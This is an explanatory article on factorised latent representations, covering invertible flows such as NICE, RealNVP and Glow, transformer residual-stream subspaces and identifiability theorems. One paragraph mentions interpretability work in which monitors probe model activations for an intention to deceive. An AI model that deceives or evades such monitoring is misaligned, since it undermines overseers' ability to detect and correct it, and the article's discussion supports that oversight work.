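# Factorised latent representations: built in by architecture or learned in ordinary training

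## What it means for a representation to be factorised

A neural network represents its input internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Loosely speaking, a representation is factorised when separate causes of the data occupy separate parts of it, so that someone could read or change one part without affecting the rest. Some researchers have designed networks that must have this structure, and more recently others have looked for it in networks that had only ordinary training. The two groups often mean different things by "factorised".

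### Language, topic and the residual stream

In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) built 48-sentence documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and between two topics, a house and a field, every four. No label in the text marks either change, so a reader has to infer both from the words. Language and topic are latent factors, meaning unobserved variables that help generate the data and can vary separately.

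A language model receives such a text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its basic training is next-token prediction, in which the model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Information about the text's language and topic improves these predictions, although the training objective doesn't refer to either. In an English passage about a house, for example, *Küche* (German for "kitchen") is unlikely to come next even though it fits the topic, and *tractor* is unlikely even though it is English.

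Most language models are transformers. A transformer converts each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running result at each position in the text the residual stream. This vector is the sum of the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added to it so far. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

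A subspace of this vector space is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat region through the origin. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other, so a layer can write to one without changing the information in the other. Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole residual stream, along with all the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The individual coordinates of the residual stream therefore have no special significance, and it makes more sense to study directions and subspaces.

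Researchers test whether the vector encodes the text's language by fitting a linear probe on labelled examples. The probe predicts the language from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. A probe that works on new text shows that the information is present and linearly readable, but reveals much less about how the network arranges it. Suppose a network had four coordinates, one each for English-house, English-field, German-house and German-field, and set the one matching the text to 1 and the others to 0. Adding the first two coordinates would give a perfect probe for English, and adding the first and third would give a perfect probe for house, even though the network has no separate part for either factor. Zhang and Marin-Llobet also warn that two variables can both be decodable whether they use shared directions or separate ones.

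### Three properties under one word

**Independent latents** are coordinates whose joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities:

p(h₁, h₂, …, h_D) = p(h₁) · p(h₂) · … · p(h_D)

A representation is factorised when its coordinates are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. Dinh, Krueger and Bengio (2014), in *NICE*, made this the explicit goal of their network. The idea goes back to the factorial codes in *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989). They wanted sensory variables to be independent because the probability of any combination of events then follows from the probabilities of the single variables. The definition depends only on how often the coordinates take particular values, separately and together, and not on the true causes of the data.

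**Disentangled representations** are defined in relation to the true factors behind the data. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives what it calls the most commonly understood definition, a one-to-one correspondence between factors and dimensions. The exact wording varies, as the survey in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) shows. Some definitions require that a change in one coordinate correspond to a change in one factor, while others require that a change in one factor move only one coordinate. A network that spreads language over two coordinates and puts nothing else there meets the first requirement but not the second. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) gives a formal version that allows for groups of coordinates, in which each learned component depends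 only on its own source factors, and varying it changes the decoded observation exactly as varying those factors would. Groups are needed in practice because a factor with several unordered states does not fit naturally into one number. The working definition is therefore that each coordinate, or group of coordinates, tracks one true factor and no other.

A **direct-sum representation** gives each factor its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, and adds the factors' vectors. The vector for an English sentence about a house is an English vector plus a house vector, and switching to German shifts the sum by the same vector whatever the topic. Papers on transformers usually call this a "factored representation". The term describes the geometry of the vectors, not how often English and house occur together.

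Very small examples are enough to distinguish these properties. In them, ℓ is the language (+1 for English, −1 for German) and t is the topic (+1 for house, −1 for field).

| Coordinates | How the factors vary | Independent latents | Disentangled | One subspace per factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ and t | two fair coins | yes | yes | yes |
| ℓ and ℓ·t | two fair coins | yes | no | no |
| ℓ and t | English mostly with house | no | yes | yes |
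| ℓ + t and ℓ − t | two fair coins | no | no | yes |
| x + y and x − y | x and y independent, standard normal | yes | no | yes |
| one per combination | two fair coins | no | no | no |

In the second row, the coordinate ℓ·t records whether language and topic "match", where English with house and German with field count as matches. When fair coins decide both factors, a match is equally likely in either language, so the two coordinates are independent. They also lose no information. But the topic has no coordinate of its own. The two house cases sit at diagonally opposite corners of a square and the two field cases at the other corners, so no straight line separates the topics and every linear probe for topic fails.

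With the two normally distributed factors x and y, both coordinates are equal mixtures of both factors but are still perfectly independent, so statistical independence is not enough to distinguish this pair from the original one. *Longitudinal Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes a case from brain imaging. Gender and brain size both influence brain shape, and they are strongly correlated. A standard statistical method could extract two independent directions from the scans, but it would be unclear what either direction means in terms of gender or size.

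A disentangled representation need not have independent coordinates if the factors it represents are correlated. In Roth and colleagues' example, photographs show cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. A network with one coordinate for the animal and another for the background is disentangled, and the two coordinates lie on perpendicular axes, but they are not independent because animal and background are correlated. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) makes the same point with simple drawn shapes whose scale and orientation correlate. Scale and orientation still have independent support, a weaker property than independence, which means that every scale can occur with every orientation, even if some pairs are rare. Roth and colleagues say that standard methods "conflate" disentanglement with independence, and propose aiming for independent support instead.

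Treating separate coordinates as necessarily independent can prevent disentanglement. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proves, under stated assumptions, that if the true factors correlate, a generative model with independent latents that matches the data exactly cannot be disentangled. For example, suppose half the animals in a set of pictures are cows, and half the backgrounds are grass and the rest sand. A model with separate, independent coordinates for animal and background would make a quarter of its pictures cows on sand, however rare those are in the data. To match the true frequencies, it has to mix the factors.

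Correlation between factors also makes disentanglement harder to recognise. A coordinate that records that a fruit is banana-shaped also gives information about its colour, since most bananas are yellow. Almudévar and Ortega therefore require that, once the shape is known, the shape coordinate carries no further information about the other factors. They write this as I(Z; other factors | own factor) = 0, where Z is the coordinate and I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another. Likewise, if a probe finds the topic in the part of a network that holds the language, the network may be mixing the two, or English texts may be about houses more often than texts in other languages.

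The three properties are not fully independent. Coordinates that each track one factor lie on perpendicular axes, so a disentangled representation has one subspace per factor. But a representation can have one subspace per factor without being disentangled. For example, the coordinates ℓ + t and ℓ − t each mix language (ℓ) and topic (t), but changing the language moves the point along one diagonal and changing the topic moves it along the other. This distinction hardly matters for the residual stream, because its coordinates are arbitrary.

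### The dimension count

So far the language and topic of each sentence have been certain, but a model reading from left to right often has too little text to determine them. A sentence that opens with *In* could be English or German, so the model needs a probability for each to predict well. A factor with three possible states has three probabilities, but two numbers are enough to specify them because all three must sum to one.

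*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of storing such probabilities for several factors at once. A joint representation has a probability for every combination of states. Five factors with three states each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and because the probabilities sum to one, they vary in 242 dimensions. A direct-sum representation stores the probabilities for each factor separately and needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. With ten such factors, the joint representation needs 59,048 dimensions and the direct-sum representation needs 20. In general, if factor n has dₙ states, the joint representation needs the product of all the dₙ, minus one, which grows exponentially with the number of factors. The direct-sum representation needs the sum of the terms dₙ − 1, which grows linearly.

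For two factors with two states each, storing the factors separately only reduces the number of dimensions from three to two, but this case shows what information can be lost. Let p be the probability that the text is English and q the probability that it is about the house. If language and topic are independent given the evidence, the four joint probabilities are pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). All of them follow from p and q, so the larger representation adds nothing. Now suppose that the evidence leaves just two possibilities, English-house and German-field, each with probability one half. Storing the factors separately gives p = ½ and q = ½, the same values as when all four combinations are equally likely. This loses the link between language and topic, and predictions that depend on it get worse. A direct-sum representation needs fewer dimensions whenever at least two factors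 are uncertain, but it is exact only if those factors are independent given the evidence.

Ordinary prose involves far more than ten three-state factors, yet a joint representation of just ten would need more dimensions than many residual streams have. Shai and colleagues infer that the largest models must be under extreme pressure to factor. This saving is a reason to look for factorised representations, but it cannot show whether training will produce them. Barlow made a similar argument about the brain, but in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001) he judged that he had overemphasised compression and saving neurons.

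Shai and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit from activations to each factor's probabilities can succeed whether the network stores the factors jointly or separately. They can test which it does by counting the dimensions the activations occupy, since joint storage predicts 242 and separate storage predicts 10.

### Building the structure in, or finding it after training

Dinh and colleagues factorised the representation by design. They stack units called coupling layers to make a network that is invertible, meaning that one can compute its input exactly from its output. They train it so that the outputs fit a factorial prior, a target distribution that is a product of one-dimensional distributions. They wanted to model complicated data such as images, and they considered a representation good if its distribution is easy to model, as it is when the coordinates are independent.

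The other route is to train an ordinary transformer on next-token prediction, or take an already trained one, and look for separate subspaces in its residual stream. Shai and colleagues report finding them in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with known factors. They cite *NICE* as an architecture meant to force factored representations, and write that in their experiments ordinary networks "do this" without a new architecture. But *NICE* aims for independent coordinates, whatever they represent, while the transformer result concerns orthogonal subspaces that match known factors, which may be correlated. Achieving one therefore does not establish the other.

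Whether factorised representations require a special architecture or also arise in ordinary training matters a great deal for interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. A residual stream with thousands of dimensions is far too large to understand at once. Shai and colleagues hope that if it splits into small subspaces, one per factor, researchers can study them one at a time and perhaps change one behaviour without affecting the rest. The language models now in wide use are ordinary transformers, designed without built-in independent latents. If only special architectures give usable factors, these models would have to be rebuilt before researchers could study them this way. If ordinary training gives usable factors too, researchers still have to find the subspaces in a model whose factors nobody has listed in advance, which Shai and colleagues say will need new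 tools.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to decompose models into interpretable components, but has now shifted substantially towards work that can help safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor them increasingly have to inspect the activations directly. They might use a probe to watch for a single variable, such as an intention to deceive. Whether the probe's alarms can be trusted depends partly on whether that variable has its own directions or shares them with something harmless.

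## How invertible networks build in independent latents

NICE, short for non-linear independent components estimation, turns each data point x into a latent vector h = f(x) of the same length. Dinh and colleagues train f to make the coordinates of h independent. They also need to invert f, because they generate a new image by drawing independent latents at random and computing the corresponding x.

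Two variables are enough to illustrate the whole method. Suppose x₁ and a noise term ε are independent, each with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and x₂ = x₁² + ε, so the plotted points scatter around a parabola. The two variables are strongly dependent, since x₂ is near 9 when x₁ is 3 or −3 and near 0 when x₁ is 0. Yet their correlation is exactly zero, because the downward trend on the left side of the parabola cancels the upward trend on the right. A method that only removes correlations, such as principal component analysis, would therefore leave the dependence in place.

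### Scoring a transformation

Training needs a score for how well f is doing, and NICE uses the probability density that the model assigns to the data. The model starts from a factorial prior p_H, usually a product of standard normal or logistic distributions. The change-of-variables formula converts this into a density for x:

log p_X(x) = log p_H(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

The first term is large when f maps x to a point where the prior density is high. The second term involves the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches or shrinks a small volume around x.

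Without the second term, f could get a good score by squeezing all the data towards the peak of the prior. For example, if f leaves the point (1, 2) from the parabola unchanged, its log density under two standard normals is −4.34. If f divides both coordinates by 10, the point moves to (0.1, 0.2) and the first term rises to −1.86, although the coordinates are still as dependent as before. But f now shrinks areas by a factor of 100, so the second term is −4.61 and the total falls to −6.47.

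Computing the determinant of a general network's Jacobian for every training image would be far too slow. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, which gives a Jacobian with over nine million entries. Dinh and colleagues therefore designed a layer whose determinant they knew in advance.

### The additive coupling layer

A coupling layer splits its input into two blocks, x₁ and x₂. It copies the first block and adds a function of it to the second:

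y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁)

Here m can be any function at all, and in NICE it is a deep neural network. To invert the layer, subtract what it added:

x₁ = y₁
x₂ = y₂ − m(y₁)

This works because the first block passes through unchanged, so the inverse pass can compute the same m(x₁). It never has to invert m itself, so m can be arbitrarily complex.

For the parabola, the ideal choice is m(x₁) = −x₁². The layer then maps (1, 2) to (1, 1) and, in general, (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, ε), where x₁ and ε are independent because the data were generated that way. The inverse adds x₁² back, so it maps (1, 1) to (1, 2).

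The Jacobian of this layer has the rows (1, 0) and (−2x₁, 1). Its determinant is 1 · 1 − 0 · (−2x₁) = 1, whatever x₁ is. Geometrically, the layer slides each vertical strip of the plane up or down without changing its area. The same holds for every additive coupling layer, because the complicated derivatives of m all sit on one side of the diagonal, where they don't affect the determinant. The second term of the formula is therefore log 1 = 0, and the log density of the point (1, 2) is

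−½(1² + 1²) − log 2π ≈ −2.84

This is also its true log density, since the layer has exactly undone the process that generated the data.

### Stacking layers and rescaling

One coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged, so NICE stacks several and swaps the roles of the two blocks each time. Dinh and colleagues note that at least three layers are necessary for every dimension to influence every other, and they used four. Call the blocks A and B, each with many entries. The first layer adds a function of A to B. The second adds a function of the new B to A, so each entry of A now depends on the whole input. But each entry of B still depends only on A and on its own old value, not on the other entries of B. A third layer adds a function of the new A to B, which makes each entry of B depend on the others too.

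A stack of additive layers preserves volume, which limits the distributions it can model. If the noise in the parabola had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the points would lie closer to the curve and their density would reach about 1.6. Two independent standard normals have a joint density of at most about 0.16, and no volume-preserving map can raise that maximum. NICE therefore ends with a scaling layer that multiplies each latent i by a learned number Sᵢᵢ and adds log |Sᵢᵢ| to the score. In this example, multiplying the second latent by 10 makes the noise standard normal again.

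A large learned scale Sᵢᵢ means that latent i varied little before rescaling, so Dinh and colleagues use 1/Sᵢᵢ to rank the latents by importance, much as principal component analysis ranks its directions.

Training adjusts all the weights to maximise the average log density of the training examples, which the formula gives exactly. Variational autoencoders, the main alternative at the time, use a separate encoder and decoder that only approximately invert each other, and their training maximises a lower bound on it. On the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs, NICE reached a log-likelihood of 5,372, against 3,622 for the best earlier result the NICE team knew of, which was itself a lower bound. The team also generated images and filled in missing parts of handwritten digits, but did not directly test whether the latents of real images had become independent.

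### What the design guarantees

The network is invertible whatever its weights are, even before training. Training aims to make the latents independent, and they become so only to the extent that the model fits the data. In the parabola example, where x₂ = x₁² + ε, suppose training has found only half of the right correction, so the layer subtracts ½x₁² from x₂. The layer is still invertible, but its second output is ½x₁² + ε, which depends on x₁.

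| What the layer does to x₂ | (1, 2) becomes | Invertible | Latents independent | Mean log density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 2) | yes | no | −4.34 |
| subtracts ½x₁² | (1, 1.5) | yes | no | −3.21 |
| subtracts x₁² | (1, 1) | yes | yes | −2.84 |
| adds x₁² | (1, 3) | yes | no | −8.84 |

The model with the half-correction would still draw independent latents when sampling, but its samples would follow a parabola that is too flat. The latents it computes from real data would be dependent.

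The gap between a model's mean log density and the best possible value measures this failure exactly. It equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch, between the actual distribution of the latents and the factorial prior. For the half-correction, the gap is 0.375. It is zero only if the latents are exactly independent and each has the distribution the prior prescribes. A real network will rarely reach zero. In NICE, for example, the coupling functions are piecewise linear, so they could only approximate x₁² with short straight segments.

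Even a perfect fit leaves open whether the independent latents match the true factors, which is a separate question about identifiability.

### RealNVP and Glow

Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio (2016), in *Density estimation using Real NVP*, let each coupling layer scale the second block as well as shift it:

y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are neural networks. The exponential keeps the scale positive, so the layer stays invertible, and the log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s(x₁). Scaling helps when the amount of noise varies. If the noise in the parabola grew with x₁, an additive layer could centre the points but could not make their spread uniform. *NICE* had mentioned the option of scaling but used additive layers for numerical stability.

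RealNVP also handles images more efficiently. It splits them in checkerboard patterns and by channel, and at regular intervals it sets half of the variables aside as finished latents, so only the rest go through further layers. Dinh and colleagues claim only that the network maps data to "approximate samples" from the latent distribution.

The variables have to be reordered between coupling layers so that each one is transformed. RealNVP used a fixed reordering. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) replaced it with a learned invertible matrix that mixes the channels at each pixel, which includes reordering as a special case. *Glow* also replaced batch normalisation with a simpler scale and shift for each channel. The learned mixing improved the fit and increased training time by about 7%.

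Published likelihoods give a minimum for how far such models remain from their target. On CIFAR-10, RealNVP scored 3.49 bits per dimension and Glow 3.35, where lower is better. PixelRNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, scored 3.00. The ideal score can't be worse than PixelRNN's, so RealNVP falls short by at least 0.49 bits per dimension, or about 1,500 bits over the 3,072 dimensions of an image. Glow falls short by at least about 1,075 bits per image. By the argument above, the latents of real photographs differ from the factorial prior by at least these amounts. Some of the mismatch may come from single latents with the wrong distribution rather than from dependence between them, and the two can't be separated using the likelihoods alone.

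### What invertibility costs

Since f has to be reversible, h must have as many dimensions as x. A CIFAR-10 image gets 3,072 latents even if a few factors, such as the object, its position and the lighting, account for most of what matters in it. The scaling layer can mark a latent as unimportant but cannot remove it.

The latents must also encode all the noise, which Dinh and colleagues point out follows from perfect reconstruction. In the parabola example, the second latent is only noise but takes up half of the representation. A variational autoencoder, by contrast, can leave grain and other random detail to its decoder.

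Each coupling layer is also weak on its own, because it changes only half of its input, and in a simple way. NICE used four layers, but the Glow models that Kingma and Dhariwal compared had 32 steps at each of three scales.

Text raises a more basic problem, because the change-of-variables formula is about densities and text is discrete. *Latent Transformations for Discrete-Data Normalising Flows* (2020) explains that an invertible map on a discrete set only relabels the outcomes, since there is no volume to stretch or shrink. The probabilities stay the same. Suppose there are four possible texts, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and we want to describe them with two independent yes-or-no latents. The latents can be independent only if the four probabilities form two pairs with equal products. But 0.4 × 0.1 is 0.04 while 0.3 × 0.2 is 0.06, and the other pairings fail too, so no relabelling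 can make the latents independent. The review *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) also concludes that discrete flows have notable theoretical limitations.

Pixel values are also discrete, but researchers can make them continuous by adding a little random noise to each. This makes sense because brightness 101 is close to brightness 100, whereas adjacent numbers in a vocabulary don't indicate similar words. *Discrete Flows* (2019) introduced coupling layers that work directly on discrete sequences, while *Categorical Normalizing Flows via Continuous Transformations* (2020) first encoded each word as a continuous random vector and then applied a flow to the vectors.

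### Normalising flows for language

Invertible networks trained in this way are called normalising flows. Recent flows for language mostly take the second approach, and they replace coupling layers with autoregressive ones. An autoregressive layer shifts and scales each element by amounts that depend on all the elements before it. *Masked Autoregressive Flow for Density Estimation* (2017) shows that a coupling layer is a special case of an autoregressive layer.

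The most direct attempt is TarFlowLM (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025, *Flexible Language Modeling in Continuous Space with Transformer-based Autoregressive Flows*). It turns each token into a random vector of 16 numbers and passes the sequence through three invertible flow blocks, which use transformers to compute their shifts and scales. The final latents should be independent standard normals. Because a variational autoencoder converts between tokens and vectors, training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood instead of the exact likelihood.

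Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among at each step. On a large collection of web text, TarFlowLM's perplexity was at most 22.64, compared with 17.54 for an ordinary transformer. With simple shift-and-scale layers, it was as high as 148.21. Those layers model the next vector as following a single bell curve, but the next word may be any of several quite different words. The best version uses a mixture of 50,257 bell curves, one for each token in the vocabulary, and its transformer predicts the weight of each, which is close to what an ordinary language model does.

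Two systems combine flows with ordinary text prediction. *STARFlow2* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates images with a flow and predicts text tokens with a standard output layer. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (Tu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses a flow for a language model's intermediate reasoning. The model generates up to 64 continuous vectors instead of writing its reasoning out as text, then writes its answer with the standard output layer. Its average success rate on five programming benchmarks rose from 55.8% to 68.8%.

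It is worth asking what the independent latents in such a model actually are. In *STARFlow2*, each autoregressive layer computes

zₙ = (xₙ − μ(earlier elements)) / σ(earlier elements)

where μ is the predicted value of the next element and σ is the expected size of the error. So zₙ is a standardised prediction error. The parabola works the same way: x₁² is the best prediction of x₂ from x₁, and the second latent is whatever the prediction missed. The latents are independent because everything predictable has gone from them. Any knowledge of language or topic that makes the predictions good sits inside the transformer that computes μ and σ, and nothing in the flow requires that transformer's own activations to be factorised.

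Other recent "flow language models" use flow matching. As *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) explains, such a model learns a velocity at every point in space, and following these velocities gradually turns random noise into data. The path can be followed in either direction, but the model has no coupling layers and is trained to fit the velocities rather than to maximise an exact likelihood. *Flow Map Language Models* (2026) applies flow matching to a simple one-hot encoding of text, and *ELF* (2026) applies it to word embeddings that are converted back into tokens only at the last step. The method can be fast because it can produce many tokens in parallel. *Large Flow Language Models* (2026) adapts pretrained language models to use it and reports 2.54 times the throughput of a strong ordinary baseline at matched quality.

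### Invertible language models without factors

Invertibility alone does not produce factorised representations, since ordinary language models are invertible but lack them. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer almost surely gives every prompt its own vector at the last position, so in principle the vector determines the whole text.

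Their proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of any two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The team rules out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero. Gradient descent can't move them into it either, because a training step can bend and stretch the space of weights but almost never flattens it.

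The result assumes smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic, and someone can deliberately break it, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings so that the model can't distinguish them. But it holds up well in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts on six models and found no two prompts with the same vector. Their search algorithm, which uses the vectors at every position of one layer, exactly recovered all of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits.

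The theorem doesn't show how a network arranges the information. It applies to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about language or topic. After training, it applies equally whether the network stores the two factors in separate subspaces or stores every combination separately. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a related result about interpretability in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated functions to read its activations. A claim about structure therefore needs some limit on how the information may be read out, such as requiring that a linear probe can do it.

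Some language models are also designed to be invertible layer by layer, in order to save memory. Training normally requires storing every layer's activations to compute the weight updates. *The Reversible Residual Network* (2017) used the additive coupling rule from *NICE* so that the computer could discard these activations and reconstruct each layer's from the next. *Reversing Large Language Models for Efficient Training and Fine-Tuning* (Gal, Eliasof and colleagues, 2025) does the same for language models. In one of its designs, each layer's state is the state two layers back plus a function of the state in between, so a subtraction recovers the earlier state. The memory for activations no longer grows with depth, though training typically takes 30–50% more computation. The models performed about as well as standard ones or better.

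*RevFFN* (2025) splits each hidden vector in two, as *NICE* does, and cuts peak memory during fine-tuning by about half. Shravan (2026), in *Reversible Foundations*, used a reversible design to train a model with about 120 billion parameters on one machine with eight GPUs. Shravan claims that reversibility made the training fit in memory, but not that it improved the model.

These designs keep the reversible layers but drop the factorial prior. Their two halves serve only to make the layers reversible, and ordinary next-token training does not reward making them independent. In the parabola example, a layer that adds x₁² to x₂ is as reversible as one that subtracts it and would save as much memory, but it makes the dependence worse. In *NICE*, the log-likelihood under a factorial prior favours subtraction, averaging −2.84 for the layer that subtracts and −8.84 for the layer that adds.

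## Proofs about recovering the true factors

In the parabola example, where x₂ = x₁² + ε, the ideal coupling layer maps the data point (1, 2) to the latents (1, 1). Rotating these latents clockwise by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0). The log density of the point is −2.84 before the rotation and −½(1.41² + 0²) − log 2π = −2.84 after it. This is because a standard normal density in two dimensions depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation changes neither distances nor areas. The same holds at every other data point, so we cannot use likelihood to choose between the two sets of axes, however much data we have.

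The original latents, x₁ and the noise ε, generated the data. The rotated latents, (x₁ + ε)/√2 and (ε − x₁)/√2, are just as independent, but each mixes the two original factors equally.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never give the same distribution of observations. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a normal distribution and reports heads if the number is at least zero. Only the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation affects the probability of heads. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish them. In practice, researchers accept a weaker property,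 in which the data determine the latents up to harmless changes such as their order or units.

### Linear mixtures

The rotation cannot be detected because the latents are normally distributed. Suppose they are instead uniform between −1 and 1, so that the points (h₁, h₂) fill a square. After a 45-degree rotation, the square stands on one corner. When the first coordinate takes its largest value, the second must be 0, so the rotated coordinates are dependent and the rotation can be detected.

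Linear independent component analysis assumes that the data are a linear mixture of independent latents. Hyvärinen and colleagues use the central limit theorem to explain how the latents can be recovered. Loosely speaking, a sum of independent variables is closer to a normal distribution than the variables themselves, so the least normal directions in the data are the original latents. If at most one latent is normal, the data determine all of them up to order, sign and scale.

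*NICE* could use a logistic prior instead of a normal one, which would rule out plain rotations. But its coupling layers are nonlinear, and nonlinear maps can mix the latents in many more ways.

### Nonlinear mixtures

In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed how to construct, for any two random variables x₁ and x₂, a function g(x₁, x₂) that is independent of x₁, as recounted in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018). One such function is the rank of x₂ among all points with the same x₁, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each value of x₁, the ranks are spread evenly over that range, so knowing x₁ gives no information about the rank.

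The construction also works with the variables swapped. In the parabola example, the first latent can be x₂ and the second the rank of x₁ among points with the same x₂. The point (1, 2) then becomes (2, 0.72), since about 72% of the points at height 2 lie to its left. These latents are exactly independent. Stretching each one separately gives it a standard normal distribution, so the pair fits the factorial prior perfectly and reaches the best possible mean log density of −2.84. But the first latent is only x₂ on a new scale, and x₂ mixes both true factors, so by independence alone any observed variable could count as a true factor.

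The result assumes that the data points are independent draws from one distribution. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution as highly non-unique "if the data has no temporal structure". He adds that the 1999 paper also proposed an identifiable version, which strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a version specifically about disentanglement. If there are at least two latents and their joint density is the product of their separate densities, then infinitely many invertible maps f mix the latents completely while leaving their distribution unchanged. Complete mixing means that, almost everywhere, a change in any one original latent changes every new latent.

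The proof uses the rotation from the start of this section, with a change of scale before and after it. For example, two independent latents, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, might have the values (0.84, 0.84).

1. Replace each value by the standard normal value of the same rank. This gives (1, 1).
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which gives (1.41, 0). The coordinates are still independent standard normals.
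3. Replace each value by the uniform value of the same rank, which gives (0.92, 0.50).

The new latents are again uniform and independent, but each depends on both old ones. Every angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees gives a different map, so there are infinitely many such maps. Unlike a plain rotation, this construction works for any latents with a factorial density, not just normal ones.

Suppose a decoder turns the true latents z into images. A second decoder could take the mixed latents f(z), undo f and then apply the first decoder. Both would produce the same images with the same frequencies. A learning method given only the images would return the same representation in either case, and that representation can't be disentangled with respect to both z and f(z).

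Locatello and colleagues state the theorem for factorial priors and expect it to extend to other priors. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proves that a sufficiently general model is unidentifiable with any fixed prior over the latents. Allowing the latents to correlate is therefore not enough to make such a model identifiable.

### What the theorem leaves open

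The second decoder has to be able to undo f. If the model allows only linear mixtures, the decoder usually can't, so the theorem doesn't contradict the linear result. More generally, Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning disentangled representations without labels requires both inductive biases that make the model favour some solutions over others and suitable structure in the data, so that the favoured solution is the true one.

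A single additive coupling layer shows why both are necessary. If the layer copies x₁ and changes x₂, it can fit the parabola perfectly only by subtracting x₁² from x₂. It can't produce the rotated latents because its first output is always x₁. This restriction gives the right answer if x₁ and ε are the true factors. But if the data had come from the rotated pair, the points would look the same, and the layer would still return x₁ and ε, which would then be the wrong factors.

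The four layers of *NICE* can produce either solution. The first layer can subtract x₁², and the other three can perform the rotation. The second layer adds 0.41 times the second coordinate to the first, the third subtracts 0.71 times the new first coordinate from the second, and the fourth adds 0.41 times the new second coordinate to the first. The latents (1, 1) become (1.41, 1), then (1.41, 0), and the last step doesn't change them. Training may still favour the unrotated solution, in which the last three layers can leave their input unchanged, but the likelihood is no higher for that solution.

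Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, study which restrictions on the mixing function are enough to recover independent latents:

- **Volume-preserving maps**, which include stacks of additive coupling layers, are not. Even the rotation preserves volume, and there are many nonlinear alternatives.
- **Conformal maps**, which preserve angles at every point, are. With three or more latents, at most one of them normal, and mild conditions on their densities, the data fix the latents up to order, sign, a shift and one common scale.
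- **Orthogonal coordinate transformations** lie in between. They keep the grid lines of the latent space at right angles but can distort other angles, as polar coordinates do. The team proves identifiability for them only in a weaker, local sense.

Angle preservation is a strict condition. Even bending a straight grid into a parabola violates it, because the angles between the grid lines change. The intermediate class may be more relevant in practice. Buchholz and colleagues cite work showing that training variational autoencoders tends to make the effects of different latents orthogonal. This tendency could explain why these models often find meaningful factors despite the impossibility theorem, although it would not guarantee that they do.

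### Adding an observed variable

Extra information about each data point can also restore identifiability. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that the data include an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, a time index or the previous data points in a series. The prior then has to factorise separately for each value of u:

p(z | u) = p(z₁ | u) · p(z₂ | u) · … · p(zₙ | u)

For example, suppose there are two latents and two labelled classes. In class A both latents have variance 1. In class B the first has variance 4 and the second has variance 1. After a 45-degree rotation, the magnitude of the covariance between the new coordinates is half the difference between the two variances. This is 0 in class A but 1.5 in class B, so the rotated latents are no longer independent within class B, and a model with a factorial prior for each class can't fit the data with these axes.

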